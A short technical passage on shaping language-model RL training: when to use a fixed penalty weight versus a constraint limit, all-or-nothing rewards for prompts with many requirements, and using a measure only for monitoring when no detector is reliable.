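A fixed weight suits a property that does about the same harm with each increase and has no natural threshold. Length is often like this, because every extra sentence takes some of the reader's time. A fixed weight also suits short runs with a stable reward, where it is practical for the developer to try three or four weights.

A limit is the better choice when the developer can say in advance how much of a behavior is acceptable, such as refusing no more than 2% of harmless requests. It is also better for long runs in which the prompts, the reward model or the policy's behavior will change. The measure must take little enough compute to run at nearly every update, and the developer can use at most a handful of limits, since each one adds a multiplier that can become unstable.

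When one goal is much easier than another, it works better to reward the easy one only after the response has achieved the hard one. If every response has to meet several requirements, an all-or-nothing reward fits better than a limit on the average. Reflection used an all-or-nothing reward for prompts with about 22 requirements each, and more responses met all of them than when it averaged the scores.

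Shapira and colleagues' penalty suits a yes-or-no property whose starting level is already acceptable. A developer can compute the penalty from scored samples before training and use it as the starting value for a fixed weight or a multiplier. If no detector is reliable enough to train against, it is safer to use the measure only for monitoring. The developer can still influence the property by filtering the supervised examples or collecting better comparisons.
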